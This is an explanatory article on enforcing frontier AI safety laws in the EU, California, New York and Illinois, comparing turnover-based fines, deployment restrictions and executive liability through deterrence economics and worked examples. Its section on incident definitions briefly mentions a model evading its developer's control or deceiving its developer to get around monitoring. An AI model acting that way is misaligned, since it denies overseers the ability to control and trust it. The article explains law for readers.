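# Enforcing AI safety rules: fines tied to revenue, limits on deployment and the personal liability of executives

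## The rules, the enforcers and the sanctions available

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and the American states of California, New York and Illinois passed laws that place safety duties on frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Until then, testing these models for severe dangers depended on voluntary promises by the companies. The laws require the largest developers to test for severe risks, report serious incidents, tell the truth about what they find, and secure their models against theft. They also give legal force to the safety framework, a developer's published account of how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them.

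The four laws require much the same conduct, but the sanctions for breaking them differ a good deal. The European Commission can fine a company a share of its worldwide turnover (its total sales revenue in a financial year) and can ask it to take a model off the market. In the American states, an attorney general has to go to court to seek a penalty, which the statute caps at a fixed amount.

### The four laws

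The EU AI Act (2024) covers providers of general-purpose AI models and puts extra duties on providers of the most capable ones, which it calls models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice introduces the safety framework. *Article 88, EU AI Act* (2024) gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, sole power to enforce these rules and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. The enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

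The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first American state law on frontier AI safety and has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework. The others must publish a basic transparency report when they release a model, report serious incidents, and be truthful in any statements about risk. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, but the statute gives it no power to impose sanctions.

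The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now uses California's thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced a definition of large developers based on compute with the $500 million revenue test, and cut the maximum fines a court may impose to a tenth of their original level. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, treat the amended text, which Governor Kathy Hochul has signed, as final.

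New York divides enforcement between two bodies. The attorney general sues over safety violations, and announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to The National Law Review. The second body is the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. DIGIT registers large developers, receives their reports and can write further rules. Those developers pay its costs in proportional shares. The Paypers reported that a new research centre at Binghamton University will work with DIGIT to review the frameworks that companies submit.

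Illinois came third, after California and New York, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* traces much of the law's content to those two states' laws. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of the developer's compliance. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit and the duty to publish a framework don't start until 1 January 2028. The duties that start in 2027 are mainly registration, transparency reports and incident reporting. The state's emergency management agency handles filings, and only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties.

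Under all three state laws, the duties to report incidents and to avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk bind every frontier developer, but the civil penalties apply only to large ones. A company that trains a model above the compute threshold but earns less than $500 million therefore faces no civil penalty for breaching these duties, unless another law covers the same conduct.

As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom cited "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" when he signed SB 53, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A White House executive order seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and reduced federal broadband funding, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, from the privacy professionals' association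 IAPP. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the three laws stand unless Congress or a court displaces them.

The states left room for federal rules. California and New York may accept an equivalent federal scheme for incident reporting in place of their own. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

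### What counts as a breach

The state laws depend heavily on the developer's safety framework. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become dangerous, the use of outside testers, and the safeguards that follow from a bad result. The New York and Illinois laws repeat the list with small changes. None of the three prescribes a particular test or sets a level of danger above which a developer must hold a model back. The developer makes those choices, and the state can penalise it for departing from them. In American law, the duty to test for severe risks is therefore largely a duty to follow one's own framework, and a developer can reduce its exposure to penalties by promising less.

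A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it cannot loosen the document quietly. New York also requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each subject, where the California and Illinois laws use the word "approaches". That might give New York's enforcers slightly more to use against a vague framework, though a court would have to decide how much the wording matters. European law differs more fundamentally, because the regulation itself requires a company to evaluate a model with systemic risk, whatever the company has promised.

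The states share a precise definition of "severe". They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

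Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Under the provision on theft, stealing a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and whoever copies them can run the model. Deception by a model can count without any injury if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and the deception demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

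The states regulate security the same way they regulate testing. They require a framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights and can then hold the developer to that description, but they set no security standard of their own.

The states forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbid large developers from making such statements about compliance with their own frameworks. A statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances does not violate these rules. The European rules concentrate on what a company tells its regulator. The European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) allows the Commission to send a provider a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers that is usually the first step in an investigation. A misleading or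 incomplete reply can lead to a fine even if the model breaks no rule. The state statutes contain no general power to demand information, although Illinois officials can ask to see the audit report. An attorney general who wants a developer's internal test results has to rely on investigative powers from other laws.

These duties apply less fully to internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. The state statutes define "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so a transparency report is due only at release. A large developer must still cover internal use in its framework and, every three months by default, send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from that use. This summary is the state's main source of information about a model before release. California lets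 the developer choose another reasonable schedule itself, while New York requires its office to agree to one.

### Fines, lawsuits and orders

A regulator imposes an administrative fine directly, after hearing the company, which can then challenge the decision in court. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models this way. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Besides safety failures, the grounds in the European Union's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include ignoring a request for information and denying the Commission access to a model.

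In California, New York and Illinois, every penalty for breaking a safety framework is a civil penalty that the attorney general must go to court to obtain. The attorney general has to prove the violation and ask for a sum that reflects its severity. The maximum is $1 million in California and, for repeat violations, $3 million in New York and Illinois.

New York and Illinois add a small administrative sanction. A large developer that fails to file its disclosure statement, or leaves false information in it, can incur a daily penalty. The penalty applies only to registration, so a developer would not incur it by disregarding its own safety framework.

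Criminal penalties require a prosecution and a higher standard of proof, and they can put a person in prison. None of the four laws makes a breach of its safety duties a crime.

An order directs a company to do something or to stop. The most important kind here is the deployment restriction, which limits, delays, withdraws or recalls a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. A provider that fails to comply with such a request risks the turnover fine.

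New York and Illinois prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contact people, not whether a model is safe. Neither statute empowers the office to shut down a model whose developer has not filed. The statutes instead impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any administrative charges the company owes. The Paypers reported that New York may also bring enforcement action against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to give details of how that would work.

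Private lawsuits are the remaining way to enforce these laws, but the states mostly don't allow them. New York and Illinois expressly deny private parties a right to sue over violations. California does not expressly bar such suits but reserves its civil penalties for the Attorney General, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out in a comparison of the three statutes. California does allow employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents to sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger, and a court can grant an injunction that protects the employee but does not restrict the model. All three statutes also preserve duties and remedies under other laws, so a person injured by a model may still have an ordinary claim for damages.

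The table sets out what each law provides for a breach of its own rules.

| Law | Fine tied to turnover | Fixed fine | Daily penalty | Deployment restriction | Personal liability of executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, as an alternative ceiling | No (2024 text) | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes | Yes, for registration only | No | No |
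| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes | Yes, for registration only | No | No |

The last column is empty because every sanction falls on the developer or provider, which in practice means the company. New York's definition of a "person" includes individuals, but that would cover someone who trained a frontier model on their own account, which nobody does. None of the four laws requires officer certification, in which a named executive signs a statement that a filing is true and faces personal consequences if they know it is false. Illinois requires a signature on the audit report, but from the lead auditor rather than an executive.

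Whistleblowing rules in California and Illinois come slightly closer to holding executives personally accountable. Large developers must run an anonymous channel for safety concerns and share the disclosures with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone a disclosure accuses. This creates a record of what senior people knew and when, but the statutes attach no personal penalty to that knowledge.

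### Where the proposals divide

People who want AI safety rules to hold disagree about which sanction to rely on most. Some favour fines that scale with turnover, because a sum that would ruin a small firm can be negligible for a large one. Others favour modest penalties, voluntary commitments and existing law, at least while regulators are learning what good practice looks like. Supporters of deployment restrictions argue that if a model could contribute to a mass-casualty event, the regulator needs to be able to stop its release, because money paid afterwards is a poor remedy. Supporters of personal liability argue that executives decide whether to release a model and what to tell the public about it, yet may lose little when the company pays.

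Much of the disagreement is about facts. Even a large sanction deters little if nobody finds out about the violation, and the company that built a frontier model usually holds the important evidence about it. Other industries have already faced heavy fines and personal liability, so researchers can examine whether companies and executives there changed what they did or merely paid and carried on. For a deployment restriction to prevent harm, a regulator has to understand a new model and act before the harm occurs, and its order then has to withstand court challenges and political opposition.

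## How the size of a penalty and the chance of being caught work together

A company that breaks a rule may never be penalized. Economists account for this with the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the company will have to pay it. If the fine is $10 million and that chance is one in ten, the expected penalty is $1 million, the same as for a $1 million fine that the company is certain to pay.

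### The deterrence formula

The modern theory began with *Crime and Punishment* by the economist Becker (1968), which treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. Becker argued that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from using their time and resources in some other way. They may have the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain or lose different amounts. He meant the theory to cover all violations, including tax evasion and white-collar crime, so it extends easily to a company that skips a safety test.

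Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, survey the research that followed and put the theory in a simple form. Let g be the offender's gain from the violation, F the size of the penalty, and p the probability of having to pay it. An offender who cares only about the average result will go ahead if g is greater than p × F. The penalty therefore deters when

p × F > g, or equivalently F > g / p.

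If the chance of a penalty halves, the penalty has to double to have the same effect.

Economists usually aim instead to make offenders bear the cost of the harm they do. If a violation causes harm h and the chance of being caught is p, the fine that achieves this is F = h / p, because the expected penalty is then p × (h / p) = h. Polinsky and Shavell trace this formula to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who published it in 1789. Someone facing this fine will break the rule only if they gain more than others lose. For instance, a factory might reasonably discharge some waste if carting it away would cost more than the damage the waste does.

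Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that some economists object to counting a lawbreaker's profit as a benefit to society, and that anyone who leaves the profit out will want stronger deterrence, perhaps enough to stop every violation. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, showed that "make the punishment equal the damage" and "punish enough to deter" are both special cases of a broader rule. His rule sets the punishment equal to the net cost to society of relaxing it just enough to allow one more crime. The result can be higher or lower than the damage the crime does.

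For a skipped safety test, it often makes no practical difference whether a fine aims to make the company pay for the harm or to deter the violation. Here h is the expected harm, or the size of the possible damage multiplied by its likelihood, and p is the chance of being caught. If h is greater than the company's profit from skipping the test, a fine of h / p is also large enough to deter.

### A worked example

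In this hypothetical example, a frontier developer has a turnover of $20 billion a year. Its safety framework commits it to a test before release, but skipping the test would bring the launch forward and earn it an extra $500 million. The company thinks it would have a 10% chance of paying a penalty. The fine must exceed $5 billion to deter it, because a 10% chance of a $5 billion fine is an expected loss of $500 million, which only equals the gain.

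The EU AI Act's ceiling of 3% of turnover would limit the fine to $600 million. With a 10% chance of being caught, the expected penalty would be $60 million, so the company would come out $440 million ahead on average. A $600 million fine deters only if the chance of being caught is above 83%. California's maximum penalty of $1 million does not deter even if detection is certain, because the company would pay $1 million to make $500 million.

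| Size of penalty | Expected penalty if p is 0.1 | Chance of a penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
| $600 million | $60 million | Above 83% |
| $2 billion | $200 million | Above 25% |
| $5 billion | $500 million | Above 10% |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | Above 5% |

To make the company bear the harm, a regulator would also need to estimate the danger. If skipping the test adds a 1% chance of an accident costing $100 billion, the expected harm is $1 billion. With a 10% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be $10 billion, or half of the company's annual turnover, to match that harm.

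The calculation so far counts only the fine. A company that breaks its safety commitments may also lose customers or staff, and Polinsky and Shavell note that guilt and other people's disapproval enforce many rules reasonably well without the law. Such losses have the same effect as a larger F. They could make a small fine matter more than the table suggests, but with a $1 million penalty and a 10% chance of paying it, the company's other losses from exposure would need to come to almost $5 billion.

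### Why regulators cannot rely on bigger fines alone

Catching offenders takes investigators, lawyers and court time, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders respond only to the expected fine, p × F, a government can therefore save money by catching fewer of them and punishing each one more severely. Becker drew this conclusion and thought it might explain why eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England combined harsh punishments with a low chance of conviction. If the argument is taken to its limit, the government should rarely look for offenders and should fine those it catches everything they own.

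Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very heavy, so a larger penalty can reduce the chance of conviction. People with experience of the courts commonly believe that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In Becker's theory, this is true of offenders who like taking risks, but for those who dislike risk, severity deters more. Theory alone cannot establish whether a company racing to release a model likes or dislikes risk.

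Polinsky and Shavell add that offenders who face heavy sanctions may try harder to avoid detection. They also split p into the chance that an enforcer detects a violation and the chance that the case then ends in a fine. If a regulator detects half of all violations but wins a penalty in only a fifth of those cases, p is 0.1. Settlements weaken deterrence further, since a company will normally settle only on terms it prefers to a trial.

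Clearing a guilty company and penalising an innocent one both weaken deterrence. Penalising the innocent does so because a company that may have to pay even if it complies has less to gain from complying. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, these mistakes reduce the deterrent effect of a fine from p × F to (1 − a − c) × p × F, where a is the chance of clearing a guilty company and c is the chance of penalising an innocent one. If a is 20% and c is 10%, the fine loses 30% of its effect.

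Deterrence depends on how likely companies think they are to be caught. If offenders take a year to notice that a regulator has hired more inspectors, the extra spending does little good during that year. AI laws are so new that developers have little past enforcement from which to estimate their risk of being caught.

Actual penalties often fall well short of what the formula requires. American tax authorities audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995 and usually charged a penalty of 20% of the unpaid amount. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that someone who underpaid by a dollar could expect to pay about two cents in tax and penalty. They also cite an estimate that monetary sanctions on American corporations averaged 33% of the harm done. That estimate leaves out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits, so the total was higher. But if some violations go undetected, the penalty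 for those that are caught should be more than 100% of the harm.

### Harm greater than the company's assets

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) examines how liability affects people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes them liable for $30,000, since they lose everything either way. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because it would never have to pay for most of that damage. It might also spend too little on safety once the plant is running. Shavell mentions harmful drugs and releases of radioactive material as accidents that could exhaust the assets of even large enterprises.

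A low chance of detection makes the problem worse, because the fine has to be h / p rather than h. If the developer in the example owned $50 billion, a 10% chance of a penalty could never produce an expected penalty above $5 billion, however large the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate escaping detection from being unable to pay, which earlier writers tended to treat as one problem. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a higher fine can make up for weak detection but has no effect on a company that could not have paid the lower one.

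Penalising the dangerous act instead of waiting for the damage can reduce the problem. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. The state can fine the owner $10 million after a spill, or $1 million for using the tank at all. If detection is certain, both fines create the same incentive, but the owner is more likely to be able to pay $1 million. AI laws already use this approach when they penalise a developer for departing from its safety framework, whether or not anyone has been hurt. In the worked example, it cuts the harm to be charged from $100 billion to $1 billion, but the low chance of detection raises the fine back to $10 billion.

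A clear standard of care also helps. Shavell found that a company's limited assets weaken its incentives less when it can avoid liability altogether by taking proper precautions. If it must pay for every accident, however careful it was, precautions only make payment less likely, so it has less reason to invest in them.

The state could also require insurance. A company would then pay for the expected harm through its premium, even if it could not pay for the accident itself. This works well if insurers can observe how careful each company is and set its premium to match. If they can't, insurance may make the company less careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm. The state could instead require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can exclude poorer companies whose activities are worthwhile.

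The judgment-proof problem, that defendants cannot pay more than they have, is therefore an argument for safety rules that apply before an accident, backed by deployment restrictions. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists inability to pay as one of four considerations in choosing between regulation and liability after the event. Such rules work only as well as the regulator understands the risk. The problem is also an argument for criminal liability, because someone with too little money to be deterred by a larger fine may still be deterred by prison.

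### The company's incentives and the executive's

The worked example treats the company as one person. In reality, an executive decides to skip the test and the company pays the fine. Suppose the early launch earns her a $20 million bonus and she expects to leave before any penalty arrives. A $5 billion fine might deter the company's owners and still leave her better off for breaking the rule.

Economists argue that it may not matter whether the state fines a company or its executives. A company that fears a fine can write contracts that cut an executive's pay if she causes one, and if the state fines the executive, the company can agree to cover it. Polinsky and Shavell start from this reasoning but point out that a company can punish its staff only through their pay and their jobs, and that an employee's assets may be tiny compared with the harm. The threat of dismissal may not be enough,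 for example, to stop employees from rigging bids. They conclude that personal criminal liability can be worthwhile in such cases, even if the company can afford the whole fine.

This is the main theoretical argument for holding executives liable, and it favours prison over personal fines, which a company can reimburse unless the law prevents it. The argument also assumes that the owners want to restrain the executive but cannot. If they want the early launch as much as she does, the company's own expected penalty is too low, and a larger corporate fine addresses that more directly.

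Personal liability can't replace the company's liability either. If the state fined only the executive, most of the fine would go unpaid, because she couldn't afford it and the company wouldn't owe it. Polinsky and Shavell recommend that the company pay at least the part that the employee cannot. They also advise governments to use fines as fully as possible before imprisonment, which costs society much more.

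### Late penalties and irreversible harm

Investigations and appeals can take years, and a company values a distant payment less than an immediate one. Polinsky and Shavell discuss this discounting only for prison sentences, where the later years matter less to an offender than the early ones, but it applies to fines too. A company that can earn 15% a year on its money can meet a $600 million fine due in five years by setting aside about $300 million today. That is less than the $500 million gain in the worked example, so the fine would not deter the company even if it were certain. With a 10% chance of a penalty, a fine due in five years would have to be just over $10 billion to deter the company, compared with $5 billion for an immediate fine.

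Legislators could correct for delay by adding interest from the date of the violation, if the fine ceiling leaves room for it. Daily penalties can also help while a violation continues. If the early launch gained the company six months, its $500 million profit comes to about $2.7 million a day, and a daily penalty above that amount would remove the reason to continue. A deployment restriction acts on the gain itself, because a company that cannot sell the model until it has run the test has little reason to skip it. Daily penalties and deployment restrictions both require the regulator to discover the violation while the company is still profiting from it.

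Becker showed that if catching offenders were certain and free, a fine equal to the harm would exactly compensate the rest of society. This makes sense for a damaged building, but no payment compensates the people killed by a biological weapon. Standard theory also treats some violations as acceptable, because preventing the last few costs more than the harm they do. That is reasonable for illegal parking but much harder to accept if a single violation could contribute to thousands of deaths. Economists can represent such a disaster with a very large h, but h / p will then exceed what any company owns, so the company will be judgment-proof and unable to pay the full fine.

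Besides deterring harm, a sanction can prevent it by incapacitation, which means removing the offender's ability to do damage. Prison is the usual example, but Polinsky and Shavell also mention drivers who lose their licences and businesses that lose the right to operate in a particular field. Such a sanction is worth imposing if the harm it prevents exceeds what it costs to impose, regardless of how the offender weighs risks and profits.

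This is the theoretical basis for restricting a dangerous model. In principle, the same reasoning can justify acting before anyone has broken a rule. For example, a regulator might withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous even though its developer had complied with every requirement. The case for doing so depends on how accurately the regulator can predict the danger, since a mistaken order deprives people of a useful product.

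### Over-deterrence

Penalties can also deter too much. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out in *law, public enforcement of* that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in useful activities. A heavy fine need not have this effect if the rule is clear and courts apply it accurately, because a company that complies never pays. But a company that can't predict how a court will judge its precautions has a motive to do more than the law requires, as a margin of safety against error. A frontier developer might delay a useful model to run tests of little value, or keep its models out of medical research.

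Heavy penalties can also discourage honesty. Polinsky and Shavell cite work by Jennifer Arlen on companies that avoid monitoring their employees because finding and reporting a violation would make them liable. An AI developer could have a similar reason not to run a test if a bad result would expose it to a fine.

A lower fine for violators who report themselves reduces this problem. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $1,000 fine and a 10% chance of detection, for an expected penalty of $100. If violators can report themselves and pay $99, they will prefer to do so, and the deterrent is almost as strong as before. The state spends less on detection and may learn of a danger early enough to contain it. In the worked example, the developer should pay slightly less than $60 million if it confesses and $600 million if it is caught without confessing. If it owed $600 million either way,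 confessing would cost it ten times the expected penalty for staying silent.

Penalties also have to rise with the seriousness of the violation, so that a company that has broken one rule still has a reason not to do worse. Economists call this marginal deterrence. If a late report carries the same fine as hiding a dangerous test result, a company that has missed the deadline has little reason not to hide the result too.

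A low chance of detection raises the fine needed to deter violations, but the risk of fining companies by mistake and the need to keep larger fines for worse violations are reasons to set it lower. Better investigation eases this conflict. A regulator that finds more violations can deter them with smaller fines, and if it makes fewer mistakes, companies that follow the rules have less to fear.

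## The case for fines tied to turnover

A fine that would close one company can be a minor expense for another. A start-up with annual sales of €20 million would need nine months of sales to cover a €15 million fine, while a frontier developer with annual sales of €20 billion would need less than seven hours. California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of sales for a developer that sells $20 billion a year. European legislators therefore made the maximum fine rise with a company's turnover, as they had already done in competition and privacy law.

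### Why the size of the company should matter

Companies that break EU competition law, such as by joining a cartel, can be fined up to 10% of their total turnover, as the European Commission explains in its guide to competition fines. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, caps fines for more serious violations at 4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, according to Data Protection Report's *EDPB publishes guidance on calculating GDPR fines* (2022). The AI Act's cap for general-purpose models is lower, at 3%. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $2 billion for fixing prices and up to $800 million for misusing personal data, but at most $600 million for failing to assess whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

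The AI Act requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Supporters of percentage ceilings argue that a fixed sum can't be all of these for every company, because a sum that dissuades the largest is out of proportion for the smallest. A percentage also keeps pace with growth. If legislators set a fixed maximum when the leading company sells $1 billion a year, and its sales then grow to $20 billion, the maximum falls to a twentieth of its original share of sales unless legislators change the law.

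Economists have reason to doubt this argument, because company size doesn't appear in the deterrence formula. If skipping a test would earn any company $10 million, a fine of $11 million that every offender had to pay would deter large companies and start-ups alike.

The better argument is that turnover is a rough guide to how much a company gains by breaking the rules. A developer with a hundred times as many customers as another usually earns far more by releasing a model a month early, and a flaw in its model can hurt more people. Both effects are hard for a regulator to measure, but turnover is in the company's accounts. Profit would be a worse guide, because companies can shrink it through accounting choices and a fast-growing developer may not make any. Still, two companies with equal sales can gain very different amounts from the same violation, so turnover works better for capping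 a fine than for calculating it.

### Article 101 step by step

To fine a provider under Article 101, the Commission has to begin by establishing an infringement, and the article lists four kinds.

A provider can break one of its duties under the Act, which include keeping technical documentation, publishing a summary of the training data and, for models with systemic risk, meeting safety requirements. It can also ignore a request for information or give an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to a briefing on the legal news site Mondaq. Some concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

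The third ground is failure to comply with a measure under Article 93, such as a request to restrict a model. The fourth is failure to give the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, allows the Commission to ask for source code, model weights and the same access as the provider's own employees. It also forbids technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, so a developer that offered only a slow or restricted connection might also be failing to give access.

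Article 101 sets the same ceiling for all four infringements. Under Article 99, which covers AI systems and most other parts of the Act, the ceiling is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for misleading a national authority, against 3% or €15 million for breaking most substantive rules. A company with a serious violation to hide might accept the smaller fine to avoid the larger one. Article 101 removes that option for model providers, although they can still gain from hiding a violation if doing so makes any fine less likely.

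The Commission must then show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that ran a reasonable test and missed a danger nobody could have foreseen should escape a fine, but pleading ignorance of the law probably won't work. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a privacy case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can be at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew which rule it was breaking. The Court did not require proof that senior management knew. If the Court takes the same view of the AI Act, the Commission won't need to trace the decision to a particular executive.

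The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It must also consider any commitments the provider has made in response to an Article 93 request or in a code of practice.

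Article 99 has a longer list of factors than Article 101. *Chapter XII*, a copy of the original text from the law firm Hannes Snellman, shows that the list includes the money a company made from the infringement, its cooperation, and whether it reported the infringement itself. Article 101 mentions none of these. The Commission could probably consider them under gravity or proportionality, but a developer deciding whether to report itself has no promise of a lower fine. This is a weakness in Article 101, since economists recommend lower fines for violators who report themselves.

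Before it imposes a fine, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes. The provider can ask to see the Commission's file, although some confidential material is open only to its outside lawyers and experts. The provider can appeal the fine to the Court of Justice, which can cancel or reduce it but can also increase it, so an appeal is slightly risky.

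The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the violation or, if the violation continues, from the day it ends. Each formal step in the investigation, such as a request for information, restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years. Time spent in court does not count toward these limits. Once the decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the money, and some steps can extend this period.

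The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves its formal powers, including fines, for cases where discussion is not enough.

### The 7% tier and the missing daily penalty

Article 99 of the AI Act sets the Act's highest maximum fine, 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, for practices that the Act bans outright. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added to the Act's bans. Since 2 December 2026, a company may not offer a system that foreseeably produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, if the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

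The bans apply to AI systems, the products people use, and not to the models inside them. A frontier developer that runs its own chatbot provides both. The amendments put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a developer builds on its own model and let the office impose Article 99 fines for them. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could therefore owe up to $1.4 billion if its image generator lacked safeguards against abuse material, but at most $600 million if it never checked whether its model could help cause a pandemic.

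One defence of the difference is that a banned practice does harm directly, while a skipped evaluation only creates a risk. But a pandemic could do so much harm that even a small increase in that risk could justify the higher tier.

The amendments also introduced daily penalties, which EU law calls periodic penalty payments. The AI Office can use them to make a company submit to an inspection, answer a formal demand for information or obey a decision. Each day of delay can be penalized by up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. For a developer that sells $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, the penalty could reach $2.7 million a day. This matches the daily profit from the early launch in the previous section's example, so the maximum penalty would roughly cancel the incentive to delay.

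However, these penalties apply only to the AI systems that the office supervises. They don't cover the duties of model providers, even if the same company makes both the system and the model. The sum a developer owes for ignoring a formal demand about its chatbot can grow every day, but if it ignores a request about the underlying model, it risks a fine under Article 101, with a ceiling that doesn't rise the longer it fails to respond.

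The law on periodic penalty payments seems unfinished. Article 101 lists what the Commission should consider when it fixes "the fine or periodic penalty payment", but nothing in the article creates periodic penalty payments. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, wrote on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He noted that neither Article 101 nor the Commission's draft procedure gave any grounds, process or maximum for daily penalties, and he argued that single fines might not be enough to make companies comply promptly. The final procedure, adopted in July 2026, still mentions periodic penalty payments in its time limits but provides no basis for imposing one. The Digital Omnibus left Article 101 unchanged. A developer would therefore have a strong argument in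 court against any daily penalty that the Commission tried to impose on it as a model provider.

### From the ceiling to the fine

A ceiling limits the fine but gives little guidance on its size, and the factors in Article 101 don't include a formula. EU regulators have written detailed methods for calculating competition and privacy fines. Neither binds the Commission when it fines a model provider, but both offer a starting point.

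Competition fines began as lump sums. In 2006 the Commission tied them more closely to the company's sales in the affected market, a change that an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, *Rough justice*, describes as significant. The Commission now starts with the company's yearly sales of the product concerned. As the law firm HFW explains, it counts sales within the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The European Commission (2011) summarises the basic fine as:

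yearly relevant sales × a percentage of up to 30% × years of infringement.

The Commission can then add an "entry fee" of 15% to 25% of yearly sales, according to *Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases*, a review of how it applied the guidelines up to 2020. The fee is standard for cartels and makes even a short one expensive. Next, the Commission raises or lowers the total for factors such as repeat offences, and checks the result against the 10% ceiling.

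Suppose the Commission applied this method to the developer that skipped a safety test and launched six months early. If the company sells $4 billion of access to the model each year in the European Economic Area, and the Commission chooses 10% for gravity, the basic fine would be $4 billion × 10% × 0.5, or $200 million. An entry fee of 15% would add $600 million, for a total of $800 million. Competition law would allow that amount, but Article 101 would cap the fine at $600 million.

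Basing fines on relevant sales fits AI imperfectly. A cartel profits by overcharging customers, so its sales are a natural measure of the damage. But a developer that handles a dangerous model carelessly before release would have no relevant sales, because it hasn't sold anything yet.

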